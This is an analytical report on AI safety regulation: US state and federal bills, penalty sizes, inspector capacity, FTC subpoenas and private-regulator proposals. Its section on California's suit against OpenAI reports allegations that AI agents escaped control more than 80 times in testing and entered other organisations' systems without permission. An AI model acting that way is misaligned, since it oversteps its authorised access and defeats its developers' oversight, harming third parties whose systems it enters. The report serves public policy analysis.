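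New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53, but developers will report to a new office in the state's financial regulator, and repeat violations can bring penalties of up to $3 million. This specialised office may be more likely than the emergency-management agency that receives reports under SB 53 to notice when a report makes no sense.

California has tried to increase the supply of AI auditors before requiring audits. In *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, Ramos describes two bills that the governor signed on the same day. Sen. Jerry McNerney wrote SB 813, which his office calls a voluntary framework for organisations that independently assess AI systems. AB 1405 began as a proposal for a public register of AI auditors. Common standards for auditors would make their reports easier to compare, but developers can still decline to be audited.

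An early version of SB 813 offered developers a strong reason to take part. It would have given them civil immunity for harms caused by an AI model that a designated private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). This would have created a moral hazard, and someone injured by a certified model might have had no claim against its developer, even if the certifier had been very careless.

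In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require outside review nationwide. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan. A developer's duties would depend on its size. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that the bill was in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in mid-September. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a combined AI bill that could reach the House floor in December.

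The sponsors' discussion draft from June would have required large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Each violation would have carried a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that a federal office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would have certified the auditors.

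The draft would also have put a three-year block on state laws about how companies build AI models. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* that states had been a "backstop" while Congress stalled. An auditor with full access, backed by daily fines, would be a better check than any state has now. But if Congress suspended the state laws and didn't fund the federal office, there might be no one able to verify compliance or punish violations.

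### Are the penalties large enough?

The table compares the maximum penalties with the annual revenue of two imaginary developers, one just large enough for SB 53's main duties to apply and one a hundred times larger. The federal row uses the June draft and assumes a single violation that lasts 90 days.

| | Maximum penalty | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $50 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
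| **California SB 53, one violation** | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| **New York RAISE Act, repeat violation** | $3 million | 0.6% | 0.006% |
| **Federal draft, 90 days** | $90 million | 18% | 0.18% |
| **EU AI Act** | 3% of turnover or €15 million | About 3% | 3% |

The larger developer earns $1 million in about ten minutes. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million, and the developer has a one-in-ten chance of being caught if it skips the safeguard. Under the deterrence condition, the expected penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $100,000, so a company that considered only fines would skip it. Under the EU's maximum fine, the expected penalty is $150 million.

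This makes SB 53 look weaker than it is, since a prosecutor might find several violations in one episode, and a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules could drive away customers. The EU's figure is also a maximum, and the Commission may impose much less. Still, a flat penalty that deters a company with $500 million in revenue will do little to deter one with $50 billion, and the larger company probably has the more dangerous models.

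### Are there enough inspectors?

In 1970, British factory inspectors were each responsible for nearly 900 premises. AI regulators have far fewer companies to cover, because only a handful develop frontier models. A government would need 60 inspectors to place a team of six, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, at each of ten developers.

The federal government could afford inspectors. MeriTalk reports that the June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the federal office for three years. If half of that went on inspection, it would pay for 125 people at $400,000 each, including equipment. Hiring them would be harder, because people who can tell whether a training log is complete can usually earn more at the companies that write the logs.

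Regulators also lack legal access. Charnock and colleagues list American statutes that put officials on site in nuclear plants, banks and meat plants. SB 53 has no equivalent provision, so additional staff at the Office of Emergency Services would mainly read developers' summaries.

### How a published promise becomes enforceable

A government can sometimes punish an AI developer for breaking a promise without having a law about AI. American consumer-protection law forbids businesses to deceive people. If a developer advertises that it tests dangerous models in a sealed environment and knows that the environment leaks, officials can sue over the advertisement. They have to show that the claim was likely to mislead and that it mattered to the people who relied on it, but not that any law required sealed testing.

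A developer can reduce this risk by promising less. Laws against unfair practices partly make up for this, because they can apply to harmful conduct even where the developer promised nothing. Officials also have to prove what happened inside the company, usually after the harm has occurred. They can subpoena evidence, but only once somebody has a reason to investigate.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, is using this approach. It confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating AI companies. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that on 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. The FTC wanted records of security incidents and safeguards, and marketing materials, which would let it compare what the companies told the public with what they did.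 Curi's source said the FTC planned to make executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organisations later.

These subpoenas are the latest known step. As of the start of October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation, according to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026). Even if it finds one, it usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It can obtain an order forbidding the conduct, then seek penalties if the company disobeys.

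### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), he brought two claims.

The first claim is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. This claim doesn't depend on a broken promise, so if it succeeds, it could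 also threaten developers that promise very little.

The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that the company itself reported these incidents and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state depends heavily on OpenAI for its facts, and Bonta's office says it doesn't know the full scope of the problem because the company hasn't answered its detailed questions.

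OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said it would keep working constructively with the attorney general's office.

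The reply is stronger against some allegations than others. If every careful developer has lost control of agents in testing, OpenAI's conduct may not have been unusually reckless. But that would not be a defence to a charge of deception, because a false statement about safety would still be false even if other labs had the same problem.

The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the return of any money or property it gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The complaint names two OpenAI entities, so the penalties would total $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, or $5 billion if it counted a million misled customers separately. A court order could matter more than either sum because it might dictate how OpenAI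 isolates its tests, and the company could face contempt proceedings if it disobeyed.

Bonta discussed the case in his newsletter later that week, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No later step is known, including any court ruling on either claim.

At least eight other states have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on users, including children. Florida, which sued in June, also named Altman personally and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). These cases concern a product on sale, so they will probably reveal less about whether developers follow their safety frameworks. A few days before California sued, the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits asked a court to pause AI development by OpenAI,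 Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, as Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI* (2026) reports.

### Licensed private regulators

Lawsuits are slow, and judges are not experts in AI. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a market of private regulators. The government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious incidents, and license private bodies that seemed able to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one. These bodies would write the detailed rules, inspect their clients and compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government would check their results and withdraw the licences of those that failed.

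Officials would then have to supervise three or four regulators instead of every training run. A private regulator could also pay engineers more than a ministry can and change a useless test within a week. The June draft of the federal bill similarly required developers to hire licensed verifiers. SB 813 adopts only part of this approach, because participation is voluntary for developers.

The weak point is measuring results. If a regulator has four clients, each with a 5% chance of a serious incident in a year, it has about an 81% chance of a year without one. A worse regulator, whose four clients each have a 10% chance, still has about a 66% chance of a clean year. The government could watch both for several years without learning which to dismiss. To tell them apart, it would have to examine near misses and repeat some of the regulators' tests, which requires its own experts.

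Developers may also pick the most lenient regulator. The government could assign regulators at random, as Gujarat now assigns auditors, but that would remove some of the competition that is supposed to make the system work. In a market with three regulators, officials would also hesitate to withdraw one's licence, because the other two might not have enough staff to take on its clients.

### Would binding rules do more harm than good?

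Opponents of regulation worry most about cost and lost speed. Representative Erin Houchin, who supports a single national standard, warned that fifty different state laws could leave America behind China. Audits are cheap for a large developer. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderate one costs $1 million or more, or about 0.2% of revenue for a company earning $500 million. Delay is more expensive, because holding back a model that would bring in $6 billion a year postpones about $500 million in sales each month. The rule is meant to delay a model that lacks a safeguard, but a slow auditor can also needlessly delay one whose safeguards work, so a law should set deadlines for auditors too.

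Legislators have tried to spare small companies by setting revenue thresholds. As a result, a small company with a dangerous model escapes most of the duties. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that small companies may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future.

Companies may also learn to satisfy a checklist, and the record of certification in the American chemical industry supports this concern. An audit limited to compliance, like the one in Illinois, carries the same risk unless auditors also repeat tests and examine records from ordinary work.

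Rules also go out of date. SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a more efficient training method could produce an equally dangerous model with fewer. From January 2027 a state department must review this definition every year, but it can only recommend a change. The June federal draft would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it, which would have forced a review but risked leaving no rules in place. The EU puts general duties in the Act and the details in a code, which is easier to revise. That is probably the best of the three arrangements for a fast-moving technology, though it gives companies another chance to weaken the details.

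The developers know the most about the technology, so officials will depend on them for advice, and some officials will hope to work for them later. This could lead to regulatory capture, but self-regulation carries at least as great a risk. Capture is harder when several bodies can act independently. An employee who distrusts a federal agency can go to California's attorney general, who can sue without federal permission. A federal law that removed the states' powers would end this protection.

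Publicity helps too, since campaigners and journalists can ask why officials ignored a report. But SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law. From 2027 the public will get an annual summary without company names, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the state followed up on any particular incident.
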